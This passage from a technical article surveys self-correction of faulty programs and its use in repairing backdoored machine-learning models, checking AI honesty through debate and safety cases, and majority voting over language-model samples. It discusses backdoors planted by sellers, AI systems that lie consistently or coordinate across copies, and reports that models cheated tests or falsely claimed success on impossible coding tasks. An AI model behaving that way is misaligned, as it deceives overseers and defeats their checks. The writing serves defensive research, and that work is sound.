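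Couteau and colleagues need only an expected agreement of 1/q + ε. Guessing every entry at random gives 1/q, so any advantage over guessing is enough. The procedure takes a separate vote on each entry, and two kinds of randomisation make the vote reliable. Shuffling the rows of A and the columns of B moves the entries around, so P can't always fail at the same place. Multiplying the rows and columns by random nonzero numbers, then dividing them out of the answer, turns each error into a random nonzero error.

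Modulo 7 with ε = 5%, P is right on about 19.3% of entries. The other 80.7% of votes split evenly among six wrong values, about 13.4% each, so the right value wins once there are enough votes. The number of queries grows as log(nq)/ε², whereas earlier unconditional methods over prime fields needed a number of queries at least exponential in 1/ε. The vote has to come before the four-product formula because adding four such unreliable answers would destroy the right value's small advantage.

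Coordinated errors don't defeat this procedure. Suppose P often returns BA instead of AB. BA has the same degree as AB, so a self-corrector that relied only on the degree could consistently return BA. But the running total of differences is correct only for AB. After subtraction, the answers that came from AB all give the same candidate, and those that came from BA give a different one after nearly every step. Like the expansion of the permanent, the correction uses the definition of the function, and the proof of the one-half limit assumes that a self-corrector doesn't use that definition.

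### Recognition is not always enough

These examples suggest that the one-half limit applies when a procedure can't check whether an answer is right. Couteau and colleagues also study whether the number of triangles in a random graph is odd or even, a problem for which no quick check is available. They can again change the graph slightly and calculate the effect on the answer in about n² steps. But because they can't check the resulting bit, they have to take a majority vote, and P must be right with probability 1/2 + ε. The vote takes about 1/ε² runs, which matches a known lower bound for general methods of this kind. The comparison is an imperfect test, because a coin toss gives the right bit half the time, so if P's success rate were below 1/2 + ε, P could be no better than guessing.

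Solving linear equations is a harder case for the idea. Given an invertible matrix M and a vector y, the task is to find x with Mx = y. Multiplying a proposed x by M checks it in about n² steps and never accepts a wrong solution. The vector y is also easy to randomise, by adding Mz for a random z and later subtracting z from the solution. Yet Couteau and colleagues can guarantee success only for almost every M. If P solves at least an inverse-polynomial fraction of random systems, their procedure works for every y on all but a fraction 2^(−n^0.32) of invertible matrices.

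The hard part is randomising M. Multiplying it by a random invertible matrix would give a uniformly random system with the same solution, but computing that product takes too long. A few rank-one changes are fast to make, but t of them can reach at most q^(2tn) of the q^(n²) matrices. For n = 1,000 and t = 100, a program could fail on every matrix reachable from M and still be right on all but a fraction q^(−800,000) of matrices. The procedure would then never get a correct answer for M, although it could check one quickly.

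For matrix products, the formula with X and Y solves this problem by expressing any product through random ones. The solution of a linear system is not a low-degree polynomial in the entries of M, so no similar formula is available. In 2026, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir avoided the need for one by using trapdoor matrices, which look random to P but can be multiplied quickly by someone who knows a secret. Their method depends on an unproved cryptographic assumption. Couteau and colleagues consider the main open problem of their work to be finding a reduction that covers every matrix without such an assumption.

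## Can self-correction repair a trained model that is wrong on a few inputs?

A bank that buys a loan-approval model can measure its accuracy on past applications, but this doesn't show which applications the model gets wrong. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest seller can hide a fault, called a backdoor, that no efficient test will find. The seller could then charge customers for advice on changing a few digits of an application so that the model approves it.

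A self-corrector doesn't need to locate errors, so it doesn't matter how well someone has hidden them. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to trained models by querying the model at random inputs and combining the answers. The paper compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs without anyone having to see them.

### What counts as a repair

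A self-corrector is designed to recover a specific function f. A trained model may have no single correct function to recover, because real data have noisy labels and two honest training runs can produce different models. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore compare the repaired model with a canonical model, such as the result of honest training, that depends on the data but not on the model the seller supplied. A repair is secure if, for every sufficiently accurate model an attacker might supply, the repaired model is accurate on average and behaves almost exactly like the canonical one. The repair must also use far fewer resources than training a new model, since otherwise the user could discard the supplied model and train a new one.

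The repaired model can still make mistakes. If the canonical model misjudges a loan applicant, the repaired one probably will too, but the seller cannot choose which applicant is misjudged.

The user can check the supplied model's accuracy with a modest number of inputs whose labels are known. The repair also assumes that the labels follow a particular kind of function, which is often impossible to check.

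A self-corrector has to query the model across the whole set of inputs. Alam and Saalmann (2026), in *Backdoors in ML*, contrast this approach with randomised smoothing, which takes the most common answer at points near the input x. An attacker can defeat smoothing by corrupting the model on the whole neighbourhood of x, because doing so barely affects its overall accuracy.

### Linear functions of real numbers

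Suppose the inputs are uniformly random points in a convex region of n-dimensional space, such as a ball, and the labels are close to a linear function plus a constant. Over a finite field, x + r is uniformly random whenever r is. In a ball, x + r may fall outside the region where anyone has tested the model. The repair uses a line through x instead:

1. Draw a point a uniformly from the region, and follow the ray from x through a to the boundary.
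2. Draw a second point b on this ray, with the probability of each distance r from x proportional to rⁿ⁻¹.
3. Query the model at a and b, and extend the straight line through the two answers back to x.

The weighting in step 2 makes b uniformly random in the region, like a. Choosing the distance uniformly would not work. If x were the centre of a 100-dimensional ball, half of the points b would fall within half the radius, a core containing only 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the volume. An attacker could corrupt the entire core without measurably reducing the model's accuracy.

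In high dimensions, a and b usually both lie close to the boundary, so the repair has to extrapolate a long way from two points that are close together. If their distances from x are 0.99 and 0.98, the estimate is 99 times the answer at 0.98 minus 98 times the answer at 0.99. An error of 0.001 in each answer can then shift the estimate by up to 0.197. The repair must therefore tolerate small errors on nearly all inputs as well as arbitrary errors on a few.

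Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if the model and the linear function are each within δ/(20n) of the labels on at least 99% of inputs, the repair returns a value within δ of the linear function at every x, with high probability. About 10,000 queries, regardless of n, bring the chance of failure below one in a million. The repair needs no labelled examples, while training a new linear model requires a number of them proportional to n.

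The repair returns the median of its estimates, which is within δ of the right value whenever more than half of the estimates are. It doesn't use the most common estimate because real-valued estimates rarely coincide, and it doesn't use the average because a single very inaccurate estimate can move it by any amount.

The 1% limit comes from the need to discard rounds in which a and b are too close together. This may leave only one round in eight. With an error rate of 1%, up to 4% of all rounds can be bad, and if none of those are discarded, they make up 32% of the remaining estimates.

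### An error that the median does not remove

An attacker can still control where the answer falls within the margin δ. Let x be the centre of a 100-dimensional ball of radius 1, and suppose the model adds an error of 0.1 · (1 − r) at distance r from x. About 95% of inputs are more than 0.97 from x, where this error is less than 0.003. But the error is linear along every ray from x, so every round extrapolates it to exactly 0.1 at x, and the median is wrong by 0.1.

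A more elaborate repair uses labelled examples to remove this shift. It compares the model's answers with the labels at random points, calculates how much the differences would shift an extrapolation, and subtracts that amount from the estimate from another round. If the noise in the labels is independent of the inputs and symmetric about zero, the corrected estimates are symmetric about the right value, so the repaired answer is right on average at every x, even if the model has large errors on 10% of inputs.

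The repair combines the corrected estimates by dividing them into batches, taking the median of each batch, and averaging the medians. The more common method averages each batch and takes the median of the averages. This fails if a third of the estimates are wild, because five ninths of batches of two then contain at least one wild estimate, and larger batches are even more likely to contain one. Taking medians first removes most of the wild values before the averaging.

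This result describes how errors grow in very high dimensions, and its constants are far from practical. The theorem's failure bound falls below 1% only with more than 10³⁶ labelled examples, although the method may work much better than the proof guarantees.

### Higher degrees

For a polynomial of degree d, the repair queries d + 1 points on each ray, interpolates, and takes the median over many rays. It tolerates an error rate of up to 1/(20d). In the table, s is a number that the user raises to make failure less likely, and the finite-field column gives the tolerance of plain interpolation on a line:

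| Target function | Error rate allowed | Finite-field interpolation | Queries | Labelled examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1% | 16.7% | at most 640s | none |
| Linear, with symmetric label noise | 10% | 16.7% | 2s | s |
| Degree 10 | 0.5% | 3.0% | 11s | none |
| Degree 100 | 0.05% | 0.33% | 101s | none |

The tolerance falls as the degree rises, as it does over a finite field, but it is lower here, partly because the labels are noisy. The polynomial and the model may each differ from the labels on a fraction ε of inputs, so they may differ from each other on a fraction 2ε. The paper has no counterpart to the random curves that tolerate errors on almost half of the inputs over a large finite field.

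The required precision is a more serious limitation. A polynomial of degree 3 in 100 variables has 176,851 coefficients, so learning it from scratch takes at least about that many labelled examples. The repair needs only about 11,000 queries to reduce the chance of failure to one in a million. But to guarantee an answer within δ, the model's error on most inputs must be below δ divided by 1.5 · 10¹⁵, which is close to the limit of ordinary computer arithmetic.

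Some loss of this kind is unavoidable. On the 100-dimensional ball of radius 1, the degree-4 polynomial (1 − |x|²)², where |x| is the distance from the centre, equals 1 at the centre but is below 0.01 on 99.5% of the ball. A model that always returns 0 is therefore close to both this polynomial and the zero polynomial on nearly all inputs, and we cannot tell from its answers whether the value at the centre should be 0 or 1. Over a large finite field, this problem does not arise, because two different low-degree polynomials have different values on most inputs.

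### Functions of bits

Goldwasser and colleagues also repair some functions of n bits, again assuming that all inputs are equally likely. Every function of n bits is a weighted sum of parities, where a parity is +1 if a chosen set of bits contains an even number of ones and −1 if it contains an odd number. A function is Fourier-heavy if all its nonzero weights have absolute value at least some threshold τ.

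The repair queries the model and uses the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, a list decoder for linear functions of bits, to find all the parities with large weights. It then estimates those weights from labelled examples and adds up the weighted parities. It doesn't have to choose one parity from the list, because it uses them all. The attacker can affect only which parities are listed, and if the model's error rate is low enough, the list is almost certainly the same whatever the attacker does.

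The theorem requires a very low error rate. A decision tree that asks at most six yes-or-no questions about 64 bits has weights that are multiples of 1/32, so τ = 1/32. With yes-or-no labels, the theorem then allows an error rate of (τ/12)², or about 0.0007%. A search without time limits could recover the tree at any error rate below 0.78%, because two different trees of this kind differ on at least 1/64 of inputs. But the repair takes only polynomial time for trees whose depth is the logarithm of n, whereas researchers conjecture that learning such trees from random examples alone takes longer.

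### A threshold for any class of functions

These repairs rely on a particular formula for the target. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask what is possible for an arbitrary class of yes-or-no functions. They define a game:

1. The attacker chooses a probability distribution over inputs and an original function f from the class.
2. A random input, the trigger, is drawn from this distribution.
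3. The attacker replaces f with another function from the class that gives a different answer at the trigger but differs from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to tell which.

The answer depends on the VC dimension of the class, which is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions from the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. For linear functions of 1,000 bits modulo 2, the VC dimension is 1,000. The 1,000 inputs that contain a single 1 form such a set, because each picks out one coefficient of the function.

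With unlimited computing power, the defender's chance of success approaches 100% if and only if ε is small compared with one over the VC dimension. The defender uses the suspect function to label a sample of about 1/(5ε) random inputs, which has at most a 20% chance of containing an altered input. The defender then learns a new function from the sample and uses it to predict the answer at the given input. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and rejects the input if most predictions disagree with the suspect function. If the VC dimension is 10 and ε is one in 100,000, each sample contains about 20,000 inputs, and with enough repetitions the chance of a mistake is about 0.15%.

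Linear functions show why the threshold cannot be higher in general. Suppose the attacker makes the 1,000 inputs with a single 1 equally likely and chooses f at random. Changing the answer at one of them alters only 0.1% of inputs and gives another linear function that is just as likely as f, so the defender can do no better than guess. This attack depends on choosing the distribution. When all inputs are equally likely, the two-query corrector for linear functions tolerates any error rate below 25%.

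### Why the trigger must be random

If the attacker could see the trigger before choosing f, no defender could do better than guess, even if f came from the class of functions that answer "yes" at exactly one input, which has VC dimension 1. The attacker could choose the f that answers "yes" at the trigger, then replace it with a function that answers "yes" at some other random input. The defender would see a function with one exceptional input and be asked about an input that looks ordinary, exactly as in the honest case.

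Drawing the trigger after f is fixed prevents this, because f is then unlikely to be exceptional at the trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues instead let the attacker pick the input at which the model should fail, but assume the attacker cannot control the data. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that assuming a random trigger is unrealistic for dishonest behaviour that arises in training.

The general defence takes exponential time. It is efficient for classes that an efficient algorithm can learn. Under cryptographic assumptions, however, no efficient defence exists for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, even if the attacker changes the answer on only one input.

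Defence can also be easier than learning. For decision trees with polynomially many leaves and uniformly random inputs, the defender only has to check the length of the path an input follows through the tree. An exception that affects few inputs requires a long path, and a random input seldom follows one.

### Learning self-reductions from data

Each of these repairs requires a known relationship that determines the answer at x from the answers at random inputs. *Learning Randomized Reductions* (Erata, Paradise and colleagues, 2024) describes Bitween, a system that searches for such relationships automatically. Bitween runs a program at related random inputs, such as x, r and x + r, and uses regression to look for a simple equation that connects the answers. It then checks the equation with computer algebra.

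The method found equations for 43 of 80 mathematical functions. When a language model, Claude Opus 4.1, could also propose which inputs to query, the total rose to 64. One discovery concerns the sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), a common component of neural networks:

σ(x) = σ(x + r)(σ(r) − 1) / (2σ(x + r)σ(r) − σ(x + r) − σ(r)).

For example, if σ(r) is 3/4 and σ(x + r) is 6/7, the formula gives σ(x) = 2/3. Erata and colleagues know of no earlier self-reduction for this function.

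A self-corrector needs an equation, and each query it makes must be a typical input. If r is uniform between −10 and 10, then x + r is uniform between x − 10 and x + 10, which is a different range unless x is 0. The linear repair needed its special sampling rule to avoid the same problem. The software also checks the equations using known formulas for the 80 functions, but people usually train a model because they have no formula for what it should compute.

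### Language models

Some tasks that people give language models do have exact self-reductions. One is finding the last digit of the sum of a list of digits. We can draw random digits h₀, h₁, …, hₙ and replace each digit aᵢ with aᵢ − hᵢ₋₁ + hᵢ, modulo 10. For the list 3, 5, 9 and the random digits 4, 1, 8, 6, the new list is 0, 2, 7, whose sum ends in 9. Adding h₀ = 4 and subtracting h₃ = 6 gives 7, the last digit of 3 + 5 + 9 = 17.

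The new list is uniformly random whatever the original was, so a majority vote corrects any error rate below one half. A calculator is a more practical way to get a correct sum, but the trick is also useful in theory. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) uses a more general version, for products in a group, to prove limits on what transformers, the networks behind language models, can do without writing out intermediate steps.

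Most questions to a language model have no such structure. The polynomial repair requires inputs spread uniformly over a convex region, but meaningful text makes up a tiny share of all possible strings, and a model's accuracy on real questions is no evidence of its accuracy on random ones. The accuracy requirement is also strict. Goldwasser and colleagues motivate their work with a tax-fraud model that is right on 90% of filings, but only their linear repair with labelled examples allows a 10% error rate. They also prove that for functions with no structure, querying the supplied model is no better than collecting new labelled examples.

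As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that repairs a language model by random self-reduction. Practical work uses other methods. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) removes backdoors from language models by editing their weights, but the defender must already have identified the trigger. The paper's experiments cover only deliberately planted faults. Alam and Saalmann list as an open question whether natural language is randomly self-reducible in any meaningful way. To correct an answer to a medical question, for example, a self-reduction would have to turn the question into several others that each look typical and reveal nothing about the original, but whose answers together determine the correct one.

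## What follows if an AI system is dishonest more often than the threshold allows?

The strongest theorems about training AI systems to be honest guarantee correct answers on most questions but don't identify which questions get wrong answers. For programs, a self-corrector solves this problem by using a program that is correct on most inputs to compute the correct answer on any input with high probability. It could do the same for an AI system only if the rate of dishonesty is low enough and the questions have the structure that self-correction requires.

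Much of this theory concerns debate, a training method in which two AI systems argue about a question too hard for a person to judge directly. They break the question into smaller ones until a person can judge one of them, and the outcome determines their rewards.

### How far the honesty guarantees reach

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) addresses a weakness of earlier forms of debate. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a large composite number is prime, splits the possible factors into intervals, and claims that no interval contains a factor. A quick test shows both debaters that the number is composite, but neither can find an interval that contains a factor, so the honest debater cannot point to the mistake.

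In the debate protocol, one system (the prover) breaks the question into subclaims, and the other (the estimator) only assigns each a probability of being true. The prover then picks a subclaim whose probability it says is too high or too low, and the debate continues there. If there are 100 intervals and the subclaim about one of them is false, the estimator can give each subclaim a 1% chance of being false. The prover cannot tell which one is false, so it gains almost nothing by challenging any estimate.

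In every approximate equilibrium of this game, the prover provably answers correctly with probability above 1 − 4ε over questions drawn from a fixed distribution. With ε = 1%, that is more than 96% of questions. This result requires that, for nearly all questions, the prover can answer every subquestion and the conclusion is stable, meaning that changes of less than ε in the subclaims' probabilities barely affect it.

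Training may not reach such an equilibrium. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models with one to eight billion parameters in this protocol, using questions about long passages. The estimator's accuracy stayed near 60% in the smallest model, and the prover hardly changed its behaviour. Guan and Hou call the failures structural and attribute them to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what gradient-based training teaches a model. They do not think the results refute the theory, and they add that two limitations of their study, small models and shallow debates, probably contributed.

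In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) build a larger argument on a guarantee of this kind. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. Debate training is supposed to bring its error rate down to ε′, and continued training during use is supposed to keep it below a slightly larger ε. They define honesty as giving correct answers, so any wrong answer counts as "dishonest", whatever the reason.

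The remaining errors could be coordinated, so Buhl and colleagues assume that each one does as much harm as possible. They argue that sabotage would take some number Z of bad actions, more than the error rate allows in one run. The argument therefore covers only low-stakes settings, where a few bad actions cannot cause a disaster. They say it is not strong with current techniques, partly because nobody knows how to show that a system is not deliberately avoiding behaviour that training would reward.

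An average error rate is a weak basis for this step, as a simple calculation that is not in their paper shows. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, the error rate is 0.5%, and sabotage requires 50 bad actions. A run then has five bad actions on average. If errors were independent, the chance of 50 in one run would be below 10⁻³⁰. But the average would be the same if one run in ten had 50 bad actions and the other nine had none. The line corrector had the same problem when an attacker concentrated errors on some of the lines.

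### What honesty on each question would take

Neither paper proposes self-correction. The requirements below, and the worked example after them, are inferences from the theorems in the earlier sections.

Self-correction would require a way to rewrite each question as several random ones, drawn from the distribution on which the system's honesty was measured. As Erata and colleagues note, any function that allows such a rewriting has a self-corrector. The true answers must also satisfy a known relationship, such as a low-degree polynomial, so that honest answers to the random questions determine the answer to the original.

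Finally, the system's answer to one question must not depend on the others. A system can learn nothing about x from any two points on a random curve through x, but three points and their values of t determine x. A system that sees a whole round of queries could therefore work out the original question and lie consistently when it matters. Sending each query to a separate copy with no shared memory prevents this. Buhl and colleagues worry that copies of one system might coordinate without communicating. But a plan of lies fixed in advance would not defeat the corrector, because the copies would then behave like a single faulty program P, whose errors the theorems already allow an adversary to choose.

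Theoretical work on AI oversight already uses low-degree structure. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) studies how one untrusted AI system could prove to a verifier that it correctly carried out a computation that consults an outside source, such as human judgement. The paper cites a theorem that no such proof system works for all computations. If the result depends on every answer from the source, the verifier has to check them all.

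They give protocols for two cases. If the result stays the same when a small fraction ε of the source's answers change, the verifier can spot-check, and in one version the number of checks is proportional to 1/ε. If the source is a low-degree polynomial, the verifier needs to consult it only once. Human judgement is not known to be a low-degree polynomial, so they rely on the first case for human judges. To make a computation tolerant of errors, they suggest rephrasing questions or taking the majority answer from several people.

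The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) treats the general problem as open. Its list of research problems, *Computational Complexity Theory*, points to theorems showing how error correction can make an unreliable computation reliable, and calls for counterparts for arguments in natural language.

### An example at four rates of dishonesty

Suppose an AI system knows the yes-or-no answers to 1,024 questions, numbered with ten bits. Chen and colleagues mention a standard way to extend any such table to a low-degree polynomial. For a table of four answers T₀₀, T₀₁, T₁₀ and T₁₁, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, the polynomial is

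f(a, b) = (1 − a)(1 − b)·T₀₀ + (1 − a)b·T₀₁ + a(1 − b)·T₁₀ + ab·T₁₁.

At (0, 1) this gives T₀₁, the answer to an ordinary question. At (3, 5) it gives 8T₀₀ − 10T₀₁ − 12T₁₀ + 15T₁₁. Nobody would normally ask for this sum, but a system that knows all four answers can compute it.

With ten bits, f has ten variables and degree 10. Modulo the prime 1,000,003, there are about 10⁶⁰ possible inputs, of which only 1,024 are ordinary questions. The dishonesty rate is the fraction of all inputs at which the system's answer differs from f. A system with a rate of 0.5% could lie on every ordinary question, and the corrector would still recover the truth. A system that answers every ordinary question correctly could still have almost any dishonesty rate.

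| Dishonesty rate | Method | Queries per round | Chance that a round fails | Queries for a one-in-a-million risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Interpolation on a line | 11 | at most 5.5% | 165 |
| 20% | Decoding on a curve | 70 | at most 9.3% | 1,470 |
| 45% | Decoding on a curve | 1,600 | at most 8.1% | 30,400 |
| 60% | List decoding on a curve | 1,000 | at most 2.4% | no single answer guaranteed |

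If the system lies in 20% of its answers, interpolation is no longer guaranteed to work, because its 11 queries return 2.2 lies on average. The curve corrector still works when 45% of the answers are lies, even if all the lies support the same false account.

If the system is dishonest 60% of the time, about 400 of the 1,000 answers in a round are honest. The list decoder keeps every polynomial of degree at most 20 that matches at least 300 answers, and at most three polynomials can. A round fails if fewer than 300 answers are honest, because the correct polynomial may then be missing from the list.

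Whether the user needs outside help to identify the truth depends on how the lies are related. If they are independent random values, the truth is almost certainly the only polynomial on the list, so the user needs no help. The same holds if the lies are split equally among three unrelated false accounts, since each matches only about 200 answers. But if all the lies follow one false account of degree at most 10, that account is also on the list and matches about 600 answers, compared with 400 for the truth. A user who chose the candidate that matches more answers would then get the false account's answer to every question.

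Lies can differ from one another here only because the extended questions have a million possible answers, whereas a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. The debate theorems concern plain yes-or-no questions, which lack this protection.

If every curve passes through the same random input, as in the earlier construction with lines, the two accounts separate into two programs, one honest and one dishonest. A single trusted answer is then enough to identify the honest one.

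### When a person chooses between the accounts

The practical way to get the trusted answer is to run both programs on the ordinary questions, find one on which they differ, and ask a person about that one. Calculating the true value at a random input would take the answers to essentially all 1,024 questions, and a person who had those would not need the AI system.

Suppose the two accounts differ on only ten of the 1,024 questions, and people hold a common misconception about exactly those ten. Then people are wrong on less than 1% of the questions but choose the false account every time. The accounts differ on at least 99.999% of all 10⁶⁰ inputs, but this doesn't help if people can judge only the ordinary questions.

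This example is an inference, but Geoffrey Irving of AISI described the underlying problem in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025). Irving assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions and that nobody knows which ones. But this fraction depends on how the questions arise. Trained debaters can steer towards strange questions that are rare in ordinary life, and people could get most of those wrong.

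Irving's partial remedy lets the debater who attacks a claim overrule the human judge on up to a fraction ε of all questions. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the defender can win only with an argument that survives any set of errors within that limit. In the ten-question example, an attacker allowed 1% could overrule the judge on all ten. This would stop the false account from winning, but the true account could not win either, so the debate would not settle the matter.

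Irving's post leaves open how to choose ε. In a reader's pessimistic example, the debate is about whether one particular program ever stops. The questions that bear on that program are a tiny fraction of all questions about programs, so the attacker may be able to overrule every useful answer. A reply suggests estimating ε by having larger teams of experts recheck a sample of questions, or raising ε until the system stops being useful and then lowering it slightly.

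Asking more people helps only if they make different mistakes. If five judges are each wrong 10% of the time, their majority is wrong 0.9% of the time when they err independently, but 10% of the time when a shared bias makes them all err together. AISI states that human biases are highly correlated across judges and over time, which weakens the suggestion that a majority vote among people could make a computation tolerant of errors.

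Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that an AI system's errors will be concentrated where reviewers fail to look. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that people notice. Copies of one AI system are also likely to make the same mistakes in their research, because they have the same weights and training data. Ten papers that each suggest a new model is safe may all rest on the same false assumption, and someone who counts them as independent evidence will be far too confident.

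Bowkis and colleagues make this argument for AI systems that are not trying to deceive anyone. It is a prediction rather than a measurement. If it is right, spot checks will underestimate the error rate, and the human answer is most likely to be wrong where the two accounts differ.

According to their developers' reports, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time on coding tasks that were impossible to complete, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples on such tasks. Neither figure can be compared with the thresholds above, because the testers chose tasks likely to provoke cheating and no known polynomial connects the answers to different coding tasks.

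### What repeated sampling of language models shows

A common way to get more reliable answers from a language model is to ask it the same question many times and return the most frequent answer. This resembles choosing from a list, and researchers have measured separately how often the right answer is among the samples and how often it is the most frequent one.

*When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) analysed published samples from older Llama 3 models. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) tested three newer open reasoning models on 150 competition problems. *Where Do Test-Time Scaling and Training Fall Short in Individual Stance Prediction?* (2026) covers predicting a particular person's opinion, a task with less clear-cut answers. Gemini Flash proposed several labels and gave each a probability, and these probabilities decided the choice.

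| Study | Task and samples | Right answer present | Right answer chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bay and Yearick | competition mathematics, 256 | 88% | 45% |
| Bay and Yearick | school mathematics, 10,000 | 100% | 87% |
| Ma and Zhang | competition mathematics, 16 | 87.7% | 78.4% |
| *Where Do Test-Time Scaling and Training Fall Short in Individual Stance Prediction?* | a person's opinion, about four labels | 73.2% | 25.5% |

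In the opinion task, the model chose correctly for only 34.8% of the people whose opinion was among its candidates, compared with 25% for a random choice among four labels. The gap between the two columns is smaller for the reasoning models. But when their vote was wrong, the right answer was among the 16 samples in only 43% of cases, so even a perfect judge could not have corrected the rest by choosing from the samples.

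More votes make the result worse on any question where the most common answer is wrong. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A majority vote among 11 samples is right 25% of the time, and a vote among 101 is right about 2% of the time, but the chance that at least one sample is right rises towards 100%. *Best-of-Majority* (2025) proves that, in the worst case, drawing more samples does not fix majority voting, even if the votes are weighted by an accurate score of each answer's quality.

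Voting among several answers can introduce nearly as many errors as it fixes, so accuracy over a whole set of questions may barely change. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) reports that a vote among three answers changed recent models' accuracy on legal documents by at most about one percentage point in either direction. The vote corrected some mistakes and overruled some correct answers that appeared only once among the three.

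A vote, like a decoder, can tolerate more errors when they are scattered. In Bay and Yearick's competition data, the model was right more than half the time on only 20% of problems, but the vote found the answer to 45%, because the wrong answers were often spread over many values. Using different models as voters has limited benefit because they can make similar mistakes. Bay and Yearick cite a measurement in which nine judge models' mistakes were so similar that the nine were worth only about two independent votes.

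A more basic problem with the comparison to decoding is that repeated sampling gives the model the same question each time, so it cannot correct a mistake that the model usually makes on that question. A self-corrector instead runs the program on other inputs, where the program is mostly right. Model answers also have no counterpart to the distance between polynomials. Every sample can miss the right answer, whereas a list decoder's output is certain to include the correct polynomial once enough of the program's answers are right.

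Each candidate on a decoder's list is a whole function, so one trusted answer can identify the right function and so answer every other question. A model's samples are answers to a single problem, and knowing which is right helps little with the next problem. Each problem therefore needs its own check, and Ma and Zhang tested one that partly works. They had each model write eight programs to solve the problem, ran them, and replaced the majority answer only if at least six programs agreed on a different one. This corrected 2.6 answers in every 100 and made no correct answer wrong. When they used eight more rounds of ordinary reasoning by the same model instead of the programs, the same rule changed almost nothing.
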